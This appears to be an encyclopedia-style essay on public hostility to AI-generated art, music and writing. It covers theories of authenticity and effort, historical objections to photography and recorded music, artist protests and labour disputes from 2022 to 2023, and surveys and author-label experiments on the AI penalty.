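# Public hostility to AI-made work and declining care about quality and authorship

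## Effort, authorship and earlier objections to machine-made culture

Generative AI is software that learns from a very large number of existing works to produce text, images, sound or video on request. These tools reached the general public in 2022, and people have objected to their output ever since. Some of the objections are to poor quality, but many people dislike a piece because AI made it, even when they could not have told it from a person's work.

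The artist behind one of the hit songs of summer 2026 spent months denying to fans that AI had helped to make it. In August the artist admitted that it had and, as Catlin reported in *One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With AI* (2026), was not sorry. The admission didn't change the recording, but learning how a work was made can be enough to spoil it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a paper on how people judge AI-made pictures, cites evidence that people who rate an image without knowing who made it rate it lower once they learn that AI did.

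Some people turn against a picture or song they had liked when they learn that AI made it, but some critics worry that hardly anyone does. Jenke (2026), in *The Creation Of AI-Generated Music Isn't The Biggest Problem*, complained in July that an allegedly AI-made track was dominating Australian radio and that the public did not appear to mind. A separate question is whether people have stopped caring if a work is good and who made it, and how much generative AI has to do with that. Care here means the attention and effort that makers, publishers and audiences give to a work's quality and authorship.

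Hostility and indifference can coexist, even in one person, who may tell a pollster that they deplore AI music but still listen to it in the car. Some people clearly still care about authorship. A week before the August admission, Catlin's *Is This Song of the Summer Actually Made With AI?* (2026) gave the producer Medasin's reasons for thinking one of the world's most popular songs was AI-made. By October, the critic Ann Powers was calling "Is it real?" the most pressing question in music in *Very chaotic, not at all good* (2026).

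### Two senses of authenticity

People who ask whether a work is real often want to know its provenance, including who made it and how. But the question can also mean other things, because a listener who knows all of this can still find a song fake.

The philosopher Denis Dutton (2003), in *Authenticity in Art*, separated the two complaints. Nominal authenticity is the correct identification of a work's origins, authorship or provenance. Expressive authenticity is whether the work truly expresses the values and beliefs of a person or a society. Dutton advised readers who meet the word "authentic" to ask what the speaker is contrasting it with. The Dutch forger Han van Meegeren, for example, passed off his own paintings as Vermeers. Each is a fake Vermeer but an authentic van Meegeren, so labelling it correctly restores its nominal authenticity without changing the painting.

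A personal letter can be insincere even if the person who signed it wrote it, and sincere even if someone else did. A nephew who hates the jumper his aunt gave him might thank her in a letter he wrote and signed himself, without meaning any of it. A man who is in love but hopeless with words might have a friend write his love letter, find that it says precisely what he feels, and falsely sign it as his own work.

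The same distinction applies when a chatbot, rather than a friend, writes a man's love letter. If the woman who receives it finds out, she may object that he did not write it, or that he does not mean it. He must concede the first point but may have a good answer to the second, though she now has less reason to believe it.

A label can therefore address only the objection about deception. A poem labelled "written by AI" is nominally authentic, because the label states its true origin, but the label won't satisfy readers who want a poem to come from somebody's experience. Arguments about labelling can go on for a long time because one side is talking about deception and the other about emptiness.

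Not every use of a machine counts as a false claim, either. Windsor and García Carril Puy (2026), in *Authenticity in aesthetics*, argue that to call something authentic is to assert that it really has some relevant feature it purports to have. On that account, authenticity depends heavily on what a work purports to be, and convention settles much of this without an explicit claim. A Stanford professor writing in The Conversation in 2023 gave the example of "handmade" furniture, whose buyers know that the maker used power tools and do not feel cheated. Nor do people think less of an architect for drawing plans on a computer. Generative AI might become a similar tool for some kinds of work. In 2026 it had not become one for pop songs, as the artist's denial shows.

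The same essay also uses the psychologist George Newman's distinction between a thing's history and its fit to a category. A restaurant in Japan with no Italian staff can serve excellent Neapolitan pizza. Generative AI is very good at this categorical kind of authenticity, and a track can have everything one expects of a Drake song without Drake's involvement. For most of human history, a close fit to the category was also decent evidence of where a thing came from, because imitating a style well took skill and a lot of time.

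### The effort heuristic

Time and skill also affect how good people think a work is. The effort heuristic is the tendency to judge a work better when one believes more effort went into it. The standard evidence is *The effort heuristic* (Kruger et al., 2004), which reports three experiments that kept the object the same and changed only what participants were told about how it was made.

In the first experiment, everyone read the same poem. Some participants were told that the poet had spent 4 hours on it, and others were told 18 hours. They rated how much they liked it and how good it was, and estimated what a poetry magazine would pay for it. The 18-hour group gave higher ratings and a higher price estimate.

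The second experiment used two abstract paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half the participants were told that *12 Lines* had taken 4 hours and *Big Abstract* 26; the other half were told the reverse. People preferred *12 Lines*, and thought it worth more, when they believed it had taken longer. The preference tended to reverse when they believed *Big Abstract* had taken longer. Self-described art experts were influenced by the stated hours just as much as novices were.

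In the last experiment, Kruger and colleagues showed participants a photograph of medieval armour and told them the blacksmith had worked for either 15 or 110 hours. They also varied the quality of the photograph. The hours mattered more when the picture was blurry, as one would expect if people use effort as a stand-in for quality, most of all when they cannot see the object properly.

Judging a work by the effort behind it is a reasonable rule of thumb. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a 2025 review, points out that work that took longer is usually better, other things being equal, and that the rule misleads mainly in cases such as sudden inspiration, when someone makes something excellent quickly. Generative AI is a much bigger exception. A viewer who judges by effort and assumes that a program needed ten seconds will rate the picture lower, however good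 it is.

The finding is less solid than its fame suggests. In *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the poem and painting experiments with participants from MTurk, an online marketplace for paid tasks. They replicated the painting result but not the poem result. They then revised the poem experiment, ran it again on Prolific, a similar service, and got mixed results.

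The design of the studies may explain why the replications came out as they did. Everyone in the painting study saw two works side by side, with times of 4 hours and 26 hours. Readers of the poem saw only one time, and few people know whether 18 hours is long for a poem. If this explanation is right, effort sways people when they have something to compare it with. The effect would then be strong for AI-made work, because everyone knows that a person needs more than a few seconds to paint a landscape. But this explanation is a guess and needs its own test.

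People's tendency to infer quality from effort also appears to depend on what they have in mind. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, exposed some participants to the idea that good art takes effort and others to the idea that it takes talent. In a subtler version, they changed only the order of the questions, asking about either quality or talent first. Participants inferred high quality from long hours only when they were thinking of art as a product of effort. Someone who thinks great art comes from talent may instead take 26 hours of work on a painting as a sign that the painter is slow.

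In a 2025 paper on effort in art and AI, Arielli describes an old admiration for skilled artists whose work looks effortless, which people took as a sign of genius. The Romantics moved the emphasis to inner struggle. Since people have often admired speed in human artists, speed alone cannot be what they hold against AI. When a composer writes a fine song in twenty minutes, listeners take the speed as evidence of talent. They can conclude very little about someone who types a request and receives a fine song in twenty seconds, so whether they value effort or talent, they find little to credit.

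It is harder to say whether the effort heuristic justifies the hostility or shows it to be mistaken. *Do we overvalue the difficult?* (2003), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concluded from Kruger's study that people probably overrate difficult high culture and underrate what is accessible, so that *Seinfeld* is better than they think. By the same reasoning, disliking AI-made work would be an error wherever the work is good. This is right if effort matters only as a clue to quality, since people don't need the clue once they can see the quality for themselves, but wrong if they want the effort for some other reason.

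### What a condolence note tells its reader

A costly signal is an act that conveys information because it is hard or expensive to fake. A handwritten condolence note is a good example, since most recipients value the effort behind it more than the prose.

Suppose a widow has forty acquaintances, and only twenty of them feel much sympathy for her. A decent condolence note takes half an hour to write. The sympathetic twenty would gladly spend an hour on it, while the others would spend ten minutes at most. So only the first twenty write, and the widow can correctly infer that each person who sent a note feels for her.

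Then a program appears that can write a warm, well-judged note in one minute. Because one minute is less than ten, all forty now send one. The notes may well be better written than before, but she can no longer learn anything from receiving one, because the chance that its sender feels for her is twenty in forty, just as she would have guessed before opening the envelope.

In general terms, let *c* be the cost of the act, *u* the most that an indifferent person would spend on it, and *v* the most that a caring person would spend. The act tells the two kinds of people apart only when

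*u* < *c* < *v*.

Nobody writes a note if the effort exceeds *v*, and everybody does if it falls below *u*. A tool that removes the effort therefore also removes the information a note carried. Notes still written by hand lose it too if the reader cannot tell that their writers spent half an hour on them.

A sender can ask a chatbot for the text and then copy it out by hand, in which case only the handwriting shows any effort, and only a few minutes of it. Printed sympathy cards raised a milder version of this problem long ago, and people who wanted their sympathy to be believed added a few lines of their own.

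The professor in The Conversation makes this point about culture at large. When original content took a long time to produce, people assumed that its makers were skilled, had worked hard on it and had good intentions, but they can no longer safely assume this.

This account and the effort heuristic make different, testable predictions. People who use effort as a clue to quality should stop minding about AI once the quality is obvious, but people who read the work as a message from a person should go on minding. They might even mind more, since a flawless condolence note from a machine is in some ways worse than a clumsy one. Signalling also predicts that the objection will be strong for love songs, memoirs and letters, and weak for supermarket music, where nobody thought anyone was addressing them.

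Survey answers favour the signalling account, though not decisively. *Struggle Premium* (2026) describes a survey in which 51.5% of participants agreed that perfect outputs without a visible process feel less meaningful, and 64.3% agreed that AI art lacks emotional depth or a personal touch. When asked what shows effort, participants most often picked videos of the creative process (23.1%), followed by the time spent (15.6%) and written explanations or notes (15.0%). However, agreeing with a statement about meaning is easy, and these figures don't show whether the same people would pay more for work that somebody had struggled over, or listen to it for longer.

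### Baudelaire on photography, Sousa on recorded music

Complaints that a machine has taken the soul out of art are much older than generative AI. People who defend the new tools often cite these older complaints, two in particular.

Charles Baudelaire, the French poet and art critic, called photography "art's most mortal enemy" in his review of the Salon of 1859, the major Paris exhibition of new art. He was happy for travellers, scientists and archives to use the camera to keep records. But he predicted that if photography moved into works of imagination, it would soon supplant or corrupt art, helped by a public he thought had no taste.

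About four years later, Baudelaire sat for the photographer Etienne Carjat. *Baudelaire, a Skeptic, Shares His Photo* (Mayer, 2015) describes the portrait as showing a stern man in a dark coat and a large silk bow tie who appears to be glaring out of the picture. Baudelaire was wrong about "supplant", because painting survived, although photography largely replaced painted miniature portraits because it was quicker and cheaper. "Corrupt" is a judgment of taste, which no later event could refute. Photography became an art with its own museums and prizes, and in time photographers had their own boundaries to defend. In April 2023, the winning picture at an international photography competition turned out to be AI-made.

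The American bandmaster John Philip Sousa had more specific fears. In *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, Sousa (1906) criticised phonographs and player pianos, which play themselves from a perforated paper roll. He granted that the best machines gave some pleasure to families who lacked the time to learn an instrument. But he predicted a "marked deterioration in American music and musical taste", because children who could hear music at home without the labour of study would stop practising. Families would stop buying cheap instruments, and teachers would lose their pupils. Amateurs would disappear, leaving only machines and professionals. He also worried that Americans' chests might shrink and that regiments might march to war behind a huge phonograph on a motor car.

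Sousa's other complaint was about money. Composers received nothing when companies sold their tunes on rolls and records. A federal appeals court had just held that a piano roll was not a copy of the sheet music, partly because nobody reads a roll. At a congressional hearing, Sousa heard a manufacturer claim a constitutional right to use any composer's work without payment, then promptly agree that his own patents protected him. Sousa called the two halves of his case "fair play to music and fair play to musicians", and admitted that personal interest partly swayed him.

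His opponents used that against him. *John Philip Sousa Still Alarmed* (1906), in the phonograph trade paper The Talking Machine World, accused him of being one-sided and ill-informed. Later writers have called him a hypocrite because his own bands recorded so much. Columbia's first catalogue, from 1890, listed 50 cylinders by the U.S. Marine Band under his direction, although Lost Magazine's *John Philip Sousa vs. "Canned Music"* says that only eight of the band's members played on them and that Sousa never set foot in the studio. Warfield (2009), in *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"*, places the essay within a campaign to rewrite copyright law.

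The campaign half succeeded. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that piano rolls were not copies, but in 1909 Congress changed the law so that composers earned two cents on each roll or record. They did not get the "absolute power of controlling my compositions" that Sousa wanted, because once a composer had allowed one recording, anybody could make another at the set price. Amateurs still sing in choirs and teach themselves the guitar, but families that made their own music in the evening because they had no other way to hear any became rare, much as Sousa predicted. Whether that is a deterioration depends on how one weighs the playing that people gave up against the music they gained.

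Writers on AI often use these stories as if they simply ended happily. The essay in The Conversation asks whether images would have the expressive power they have now if people had ruled photography an unfair aid. That is a reasonable question to put to someone who wants a ban, but it is a weak basis for a forecast, because people retell the alarms that look foolish in hindsight and leave out the miniature painters. Composers also got their two-cent royalty because Sousa and others objected, so that good outcome is no argument against objecting.

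The camera and the phonograph also differed from generative AI in that they still needed someone to photograph Baudelaire and eight bandsmen to play the march into Columbia's horn. Generative AI can supply a new song to a person who has neither written nor played anything, so it disturbs the link between a finished work and someone's effort in a way that the phonograph did not. Sousa worried that children would not practise if they could listen instead, but he did not have to consider a child who could generate a new song and put her own name on it. This difference does not prove the objectors right, but it makes the survival of painting and amateur choirs poor evidence about what people will do now.

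## Artists and writers object to generative AI, 2022–2023

In August 2022 Jason Allen, who ran a tabletop game studio, won a blue ribbon and $300 at the Colorado State Fair for a picture he had generated with Midjourney, a program that turns typed descriptions, or prompts, into images. The picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which a local shop had printed on canvas, shows robed women in a baroque hall, facing a bright portal with a city beyond it.

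Artists on Twitter accused Allen of something close to cheating. But Roose (2022) reported in *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren't Happy* that he had broken no rules. The category was open to any work that used digital technology, and he had entered as "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". The two judges did not know that Midjourney was an AI program, so they could not tell from this label that he had used AI. Both said afterwards that they would have given him the prize anyway. The next year the fair began requiring entrants to disclose any use of AI, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year*.

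Hyperallergic's *AI Beats Out Human Artists at Art Competition* counted only 21 entries in Allen's category, but one angry tweet about the result drew almost 90,000 likes. Allen said he had spent more than 80 hours refining his prompts and had produced 900 images in the process. In the experiments on the effort heuristic, 26 hours was enough to raise people's opinion of an abstract painting, but Allen's 80 hours won over few of his critics. Perhaps they did not believe him, but they probably count only some kinds of work as artistic effort, and don't include choosing among pictures that a program has made.

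### The ArtStation protest

In December 2022, some members of ArtStation, a portfolio website for game and film artists, noticed AI-made images on its main Explore page. Vice's *Artists Are Revolting Against AI Art on ArtStation* (2022) traced the protest that followed to the illustrator Nicholas Kole. A colleague of his had posted a red "no" sign over the letters "AI", and Kole saw it slipping down the page while an AI picture did well. He posted the same image to keep it trending and invited others to do the same. Hundreds did, and for a while the protest images covered most of the front page.

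ArtStation's members had a particular reason to be resentful, because people using image generators often added "trending on Artstation" to their prompts. The Decoder's *Artists fight "Trending on Artstation" by trending on Artstation* (2022) explained that the phrase steered a program towards the most popular ArtStation pictures in its training data. An artist's success on the site therefore made their work more useful to imitators.

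ArtStation, owned by the games company Epic, replied the next day that it would not ban AI images and did not want to be "a gatekeeper with site terms that stifle AI research and commercialization". Moderators removed many of the protest pictures. Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators* reported that some members put them back up with the words "Round Two, You're Not Listening". Kotaku found prominent game and film artists posting screenshots of themselves deleting their accounts.

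Within days the company introduced a "NoAI" tag. According to ArtStation's *NoAI Tagging on Projects*, the tag tells AI systems not to use a picture, and the site's terms forbid companies to train image generators on tagged work. Members had to add the tag themselves, a default that Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, defended in *ArtStation is hiding anti-AI artwork images on its platform* (Carter, 2022). He argued that blocking AI for everyone would also block uses that copyright law allows. In February 2023 the site added a filter for hiding AI-made work. These measures mostly addressed the complaint about training. They did not include the policy against AI images that Kole had asked for, and Kole's complaint was also about who belonged on a site for the portfolios of professional and aspiring artists.

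### Clarkesworld and the writers' strike

The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld pays 12 cents a word and took submissions from anyone at any time. Before October 2022, its publisher and editor, Neil Clarke, was banning fewer than 25 people a month for submitting plagiarised or machine-written stories (Fast Company, 2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and Clarke banned 50 people in December and almost 120 in January. He reported in *A Concerning Trend* (2023) that 38% of February's submissions had ended in a ban by the middle of the month. On 20 February, more than 50 such submissions arrived before noon, and he closed the magazine to new stories.

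In NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023), Clarke said he had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, and he had no doubt that he had failed to recognise other machine-written stories. The magazine normally received about 1,100 stories a month, according to Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* (2023).

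Most of the machine-written stories were very bad. Clarke thought they came from people following online advice about making quick money, which listed Clarkesworld as a place to submit. Even a bad story takes an editor's time, and a chatbot can produce one faster than anybody can reject it. When people had to write their own stories, the effort deterred most casual submitters. Clarke feared that editors would put up other barriers in its place, such as inviting only authors they already knew or blocking whole regions, and that new and foreign writers would suffer most. "Short fiction needs these people," he wrote. Other sites later received even larger numbers of machine-written works.

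The Writers Guild of America, the union of Hollywood screenwriters, went on strike for 148 days in 2023 over pay, staffing and AI. According to the guild's summary of the deal (WGA, 2023), it had wanted to bar studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts, using AI text as source material, and training AI on scripts written under its contract. The studios had rejected all of this before the strike and offered annual meetings to discuss technology.

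The settlement met most of the writers' first two demands by specifying that AI is not a writer and that nothing it produces counts as literary material. Otherwise, a studio could generate a bad screenplay, hand it to a writer and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. Under the contract, that writer is the first writer and receives the corresponding pay and credit. Studios must also tell writers when they hand over AI-made material, and cannot require anyone to use AI. Writers may use it themselves if the studio consents.

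The guild did not win the ban on training and only reserved the right to argue that training on members' scripts was already illegal. TheWrap's *WGA, AMPTP Make Tentative Agreement Official* reported that the guild returned to the subject in 2026, hoping for a way to pay writers when studios license their scripts to AI companies. According to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the new contract requires studios to notify the guild in writing of such deals, including any payment to writers, but this requirement does not give writers a right to be paid.

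### If artists were asked and paid

The protesters' main objections were that companies had trained AI on their work without consent, that its output was taking paid work from them, that it gave them no credit, and that typing a prompt is not making a picture. People often voiced several of these objections at once, although they need different remedies. The digital artist RJ Palmer, for example, wrote in August 2022 that image generators were "explicitly trained on current working artists" and threatened their jobs.

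Suppose an AI company asks every illustrator for permission before training on their pictures, respects any refusal, and pays $500 a year to each one who agrees. One illustrator agrees and her neighbour refuses. Neither can complain about consent. But if the finished program costs each of them $10,000 a year in commissions, the first is $9,500 a year worse off and the second loses the full $10,000. Refusing protects an illustrator's pictures but does very little for her income, because the program can learn from everybody else's pictures. A contract that binds all the major studios can protect income in a way that an opt-out tag cannot, which is a good reason to bargain collectively.

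Paying artists would only partly settle the question of credit, since a payment need not carry a name and nobody could usefully list the millions of pictures behind one image. Users could credit the artists they had deliberately imitated, and Allen told Hyperallergic that he had drawn on the work of more than 700 artists to steer Midjourney. The objection that prompting is not making would remain, as would Clarke's objection to the flood of AI-generated submissions, because both would apply just as well to a program trained entirely on willing artists' work.

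Interviews suggest that artists differ over which grievance matters most. One painter surveyed in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) tried Midjourney but stopped using it after learning that its makers had not asked permission, and might have continued if they had. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes artists whose concerns permission alone would not resolve. One thought that consent would make the tools "a lot more ethical" but still feared that they would turn her work into images insulting to other people. Another did not trust companies to respect a refusal. A third, a musician, thought that nobody would be having the argument if artists did not need to live off their art.

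### The moral economy

The historian E. P. Thompson (1971) argued in *The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century* that food rioters nearly always believed they were defending traditional rights, with most of their community behind them. He thought hunger explained much too little about the riots. The rioters held that farmers should bring their corn to the local market and sell to the poor first, in small amounts, before a bell let in the dealers. Millers and bakers were there to serve the community for a fair allowance. Thompson called these beliefs the moral economy of the poor, a shared sense of what is fair in making, selling and paying for things, which people will defend when someone violates it. An outrage to it, "quite as much as actual deprivation", usually set off a riot.

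The crowds sometimes chose precise targets. After an 1800 law allowed millers to produce only wholemeal flour, a group of women at Horsham in Sussex went to a windmill, seized the miller's sifting cloth and cut it to pieces. Parliament repealed the law in less than two months.

Much of the ArtStation protest fits this account. Members shared an understanding that the site was there to let skilled people show what they could do. They thought the AI pictures on the Explore page breached that understanding, as did the use of their own popular work to produce such pictures. Kole appealed to the site's duty to its "user base of skilled craftspeople", much as rioters had appealed to magistrates. The protest was orderly and had a clear aim. It also used the marketplace itself, since members filled the page with the image they wanted there, as rioters had set the price of corn in the market instead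 of burning the market down. Epic replied by citing innovation and the limits of copyright law, which did not answer the members' grievance, and the removal of their posts made things worse. Few of them can have lost a job that week because of a picture on the Explore page, but on Thompson's account people can protest a breach of a shared understanding without having suffered that kind of loss.

The account fits less well where it depends on tradition. Thompson's crowds could point to statutes from the reign of Edward VI, but ArtStation, which opened in 2014, had no old custom about training image generators because such generators were new. Members had to extend older rules to cover them. One fan artist in Taylor and colleagues' interviews explicitly compared training without consent to "tracing", the taboo practice of copying another fan's drawing without permission. The comparison is reasonable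 but disputable, because a program that learns from a million drawings does not trace any one of them in the ordinary sense.

It is also too easy to attribute a moral economy to any angry crowd after the event. Evidence that members held these norms before 2022 would make the explanation much stronger. Thompson's idea does little to explain why the protesters would not regard someone like Allen as one of their own, with the same claim to a place on the page.

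### Becker's art worlds

In *Art as Collective Action* (1974), the sociologist Howard Becker starts from how many people it takes to make a work of art. A symphony concert needs a composer and players, but also people to make the instruments, sell the tickets and know how to listen. They can cooperate because they share conventions, such as scales, the length of a concert or the size of a canvas. They also agree on which task is the artistic one. Whoever does it is the artist, and Becker calls everyone else "support personnel."

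Nothing in the work itself determines this division of labour. Architects seldom build what they design, and John Cage was still considered a composer though many of his scores leave much of the music to the player. Marcel Duchamp drew a moustache on a reproduction of the Mona Lisa and signed it, which, as Becker put it, made Leonardo support personnel. Once people settle on a division of labour, they come to think of it as natural and resist changes as "unnatural, unwise or immoral".

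On ArtStation, the artistic act was drawing, painting or modelling a picture, with software as an aid. Someone who posts a Midjourney image under their own name treats writing the prompt as the artistic act. The painters whose pictures trained the program then become support personnel, as Leonardo did, but they are numerous and still alive to object. Becker also held that conventions depend on one another, so one small change often forces others. A portfolio helps employers because it shows what the applicant can do. If half the pictures come from prompts, employers need another test, and honest ArtStation members lose part of what they joined for. The protesters therefore had practical reasons, besides pride, to care who counted as an artist.

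Becker's scheme does not account well for consent, because his support personnel know that they are taking part and can refuse. In one of his examples, master printers would not let a sculptor use the marks left by their ink rollers in a print, because other printers would take the marks for bad workmanship. Painters whose work was put in a training set had no such chance to refuse, and calling them support personnel hides what they were angry about. *Art Worlds as Collectives*, a scholarly introduction to Becker, notes that he takes a non-normative view of social behaviour, so he can explain why people find a change immoral but does not try to judge whether they are right.

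The Hollywood contract establishes by negotiation who the writer is, something Becker thought art worlds establish by custom. John Rogers, a member of the guild's board, saw the definition as more than a way to protect fees. "AI generated work is not creative work," he told LAist.

### Artists who use the tools

Allen argued in his defence that AI "is a tool like a paintbrush" and produces nothing without a person's idea. One of the fair's judges agreed and compared it to Photoshop. Becker's examples partly support this view. If Cage could leave the notes to a pianist, never touching the pixels does not by itself disqualify Allen as the artist. But Cage chose what to leave open, whereas a prompter asks for something, sees how the program has filled in the details and picks the result they like. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) made much the same argument in court, saying that Allen had selected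 a favourite "machine-made image", from one or several, and that such an image cannot be copyrighted. According to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), Allen was still asking a federal court in July 2026 to overturn the Office's refusal to register his work.

Allen also said that artists should direct their anger at companies that replace people, not at individuals who use the tools. Several of the queer artists similarly minded AI much less when someone used it privately or made no money from it. Allen weakened his own case by telling Roose, "Art is dead, dude. It's over. A.I. won. Humans lost."

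The argument from access is that the tools let people make things that their bodies or circumstances would otherwise prevent them from making. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which disabled artists used generative AI to work in new media and to help with side tasks such as writing, while weighing each use against their ethical values. A blanket ban would take away a serious benefit for someone who cannot hold a brush for long. However, Taylor and colleagues also cite a US survey in which disabled people were more negative about AI than others. A quarter of the professional artists who answered Jiang and colleagues' survey identified as disabled, and since nearly everyone in that survey disliked generative AI, nearly all of the disabled artists must have disliked it too.

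Some artists like AI images that don't look like human work. One of Taylor and colleagues' interviewees missed the "pretty freaky" early pictures, in which "you could see a machine struggling to comprehend stuff", and thought them more like art than the polished images that came later. Others liked the surreal or glitchy results, and one hoped that artists' efforts to sabotage training data would produce more of them. These people can accept AI as a medium of its own and still object when it imitates an illustrator. On this view, as image generators have improved since 2022, they have become less interesting as art and more of a threat to artists' work.

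### Professional and queer artists in 2026

Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. They found that 99% disliked generative AI, and 92% of all respondents chose the most negative description. In their own work, 85% never used generative AI of any kind and 88% never used it for images. These figures describe the artists who responded and should not be generalized to all artists.

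If 99% disliked generative AI and 15% used it at least occasionally, then about 14% did both. Many of the respondents who had used it cited pressure from an employer or client. Roughly a third of all respondents said that bosses or clients encouraged the use of AI, a third said that they discouraged it, and a third said that they did neither. Those who were encouraged to use it were mostly in regular employment. One respondent's former boss had said that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai". Freelancers more often had clients who did not want AI used, because of concerns about copyright, quality or reputation. A third of respondents said that people now expected them to work faster.

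About 80% of the artists surveyed thought they were competing with AI, 90% saw fewer opportunities to earn, and 54% reported a lower income. These figures are self-reported, and the survey had no earnings records to check them against. A few artists had done well, including an illustrator who said that the spread of AI pictures had brought in more customers and shown that people care about handmade things more than one thinks. Another artist now recorded the making of most pieces in case someone accused them of using AI.

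The researchers checked that respondents were professionals, usually by asking for a portfolio, but the respondents were self-selected. The researchers recruited 35 people at a convention or through artists they trusted. The other 343 came through online communities after the first author, an illustrator who had already co-written a paper on AI art's impact on artists, posted an invitation on social media. The invitation described a study of AI's effects on the workplace, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge may have attracted people with strong complaints.

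The figure of 99% could be too high if artists who disliked AI were more likely to take part in the survey. If nine in ten of the artists who saw the invitation disliked AI, they would have had to be 11 times as likely as the rest to take part to produce that figure. If only half disliked it, they would have had to be 99 times as likely. The first is possible and the second is hard to believe, so most of the artists who saw the invitation very probably disliked AI. The invitation reached mainly English-speaking artists, most of them American, in one illustrator's online circles. The survey cannot show whether artists elsewhere think differently.

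Taylor and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024 and published the interviews in 2026. They advertised on Reddit and Twitter for people with positive or negative attitudes to generative AI. Nine of the artists disliked it, six of them strongly; four were neutral and two liked it. Only one made a living mainly from art, so most of the hostility in this group did not come from artists' fear for their own income. They talked about other people's jobs, and about art as something made for friends. One potter, who gives friends pots as a reminder that they are loved, had stopped putting work online for fear that AI would "take chunks of it".

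Fifteen people are too few to estimate percentages for a wider group, and much can change in this subject in two years. But the call for participants asked for both sides, and the wider range of opinion it drew is a reason to doubt that artists are quite as unanimous as 99% suggests. Both studies are most likely to have missed artists who use AI at work and keep quiet about it. A scientific illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that art directors blacklist anyone they catch using it, so artists in that position have little reason to send a researcher their portfolio.

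## Experiments that change only the author label, 2023–2026

Professional illustrators have an income to protect, so their dislike of generative AI is poor evidence of how other people judge a picture or a story. Psychologists and economists have studied ordinary viewers and readers by giving them all the same work, telling each person at random that either a human or an AI made it, and comparing the two groups' ratings. A difference too large to be chance must come from the label. The AI penalty is the amount by which a work's rating falls when people believe that AI made it or helped make it.

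*Where does the bias begin*, a study from June 2026, showed 65 participants pairs of AI-made paintings, with one painting in each pair labelled as human-made and the other as AI-made. Each painting had the human label for one group of participants and the AI label for another, so differences in the paintings' appeal could not favour either label.

When an experiment compares real human works with real AI works, differences between the works can be confused with the effect of the author label, as a poetry experiment that Porter and Machery published in 2024 shows. Participants rated ten poems, five by poets from Chaucer onwards and five by ChatGPT. *Beauty Is Human*, which reanalyses the data, reports that people who knew nothing about the authors gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 out of 7 for quality and the human poems 4.18. Among the other participants, those who read that named poets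 had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than those who read that an AI program had.

The AI poems therefore had an advantage of 1.12 points, and the AI label lowered scores by 0.81. If the two effects add up, AI poems would still score about 0.3 points higher than human poems when both are correctly labelled. A researcher who saw only that result might conclude that readers are not biased against AI. If the AI poems were worse, the same comparison would make readers look more biased than they are.

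Experiments that keep the work the same do not measure how good AI writing is, as Manav Raj, who has run some of the largest of them, pointed out in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*.

### Paintings, news and jokes

Ragot, Martin and Cojean (2020) found that people thought AI paintings less beautiful, novel, meaningful and likeable than human ones, as summarised in *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024). Other early studies found little or no difference. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) tried to resolve these conflicting findings with 30 paintings. They used only AI-made paintings because they could not be sure of choosing equally good human and AI ones. A computer randomly labelled each painting as human-made or AI-made for each of the 149 participants.

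The human label raised ratings on all four questions. The gap, measured by Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores), was 0.17 for liking, 0.22 for beauty, 0.47 for profundity and 0.61 for how much money the work would be worth. One viewer's average score for human-labelled paintings would be higher than another viewer's average for AI-labelled ones about 55 times in 100 for liking and 67 times in 100 for worth, where 50 would mean that the label made no difference. In a second study, with 148 people, ratings were also higher under the human label on all nine questions.

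Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, ran six experiments with 2,965 people. They ran the first two in 2017 and 2018, years before Midjourney, so the penalty for an AI label predates the dispute over image generators. In the first, 119 people rated 28 pictures, half labelled as human-made and half as AI-made. The AI label lowered ratings even though more than 70% of participants said they could not have told the two groups apart without the labels.

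Horton and colleagues report a *d* of 0.51 for this experiment, which isn't comparable with Bellaiche's figures because it divides the average gap in ratings by how much the gap varied from person to person. It therefore reflects how consistent the gap was. Roughly 7 in 10 participants gave their AI-labelled pictures a lower average rating. The gap was only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and was largest for how expensive (0.45 points) and how skilful (0.30) the picture seemed.

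The comparison can also help human artists. In a later experiment with 709 Americans, human-labelled pictures averaged 5.14 for creativity when they followed an AI-labelled picture and 4.95 when they followed another human-labelled one. Horton and colleagues took this as reason to doubt that AI will make people value human creativity less.

Outside art, the label seems to matter less. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions*, 1,641 people read news articles, travel descriptions, health advice or jokes, all written by people. Each participant read three pieces, one credited to a named person, one to a named person "with AI assistance" and one to AI alone. On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged 3.36 for pieces credited to a person and 3.27 for those credited to AI alone. Participants also thought the creator less qualified when the label mentioned AI. The label had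 no reliable effect on how original, well presented or trustworthy they found the text, or on how likely they were to share it. The researchers had expected the penalty to be largest for news and smallest for jokes, but found no such pattern. Almost no participants mentioned who had made the pieces when asked to explain their choices between them.

### Labels on fiction and literary style

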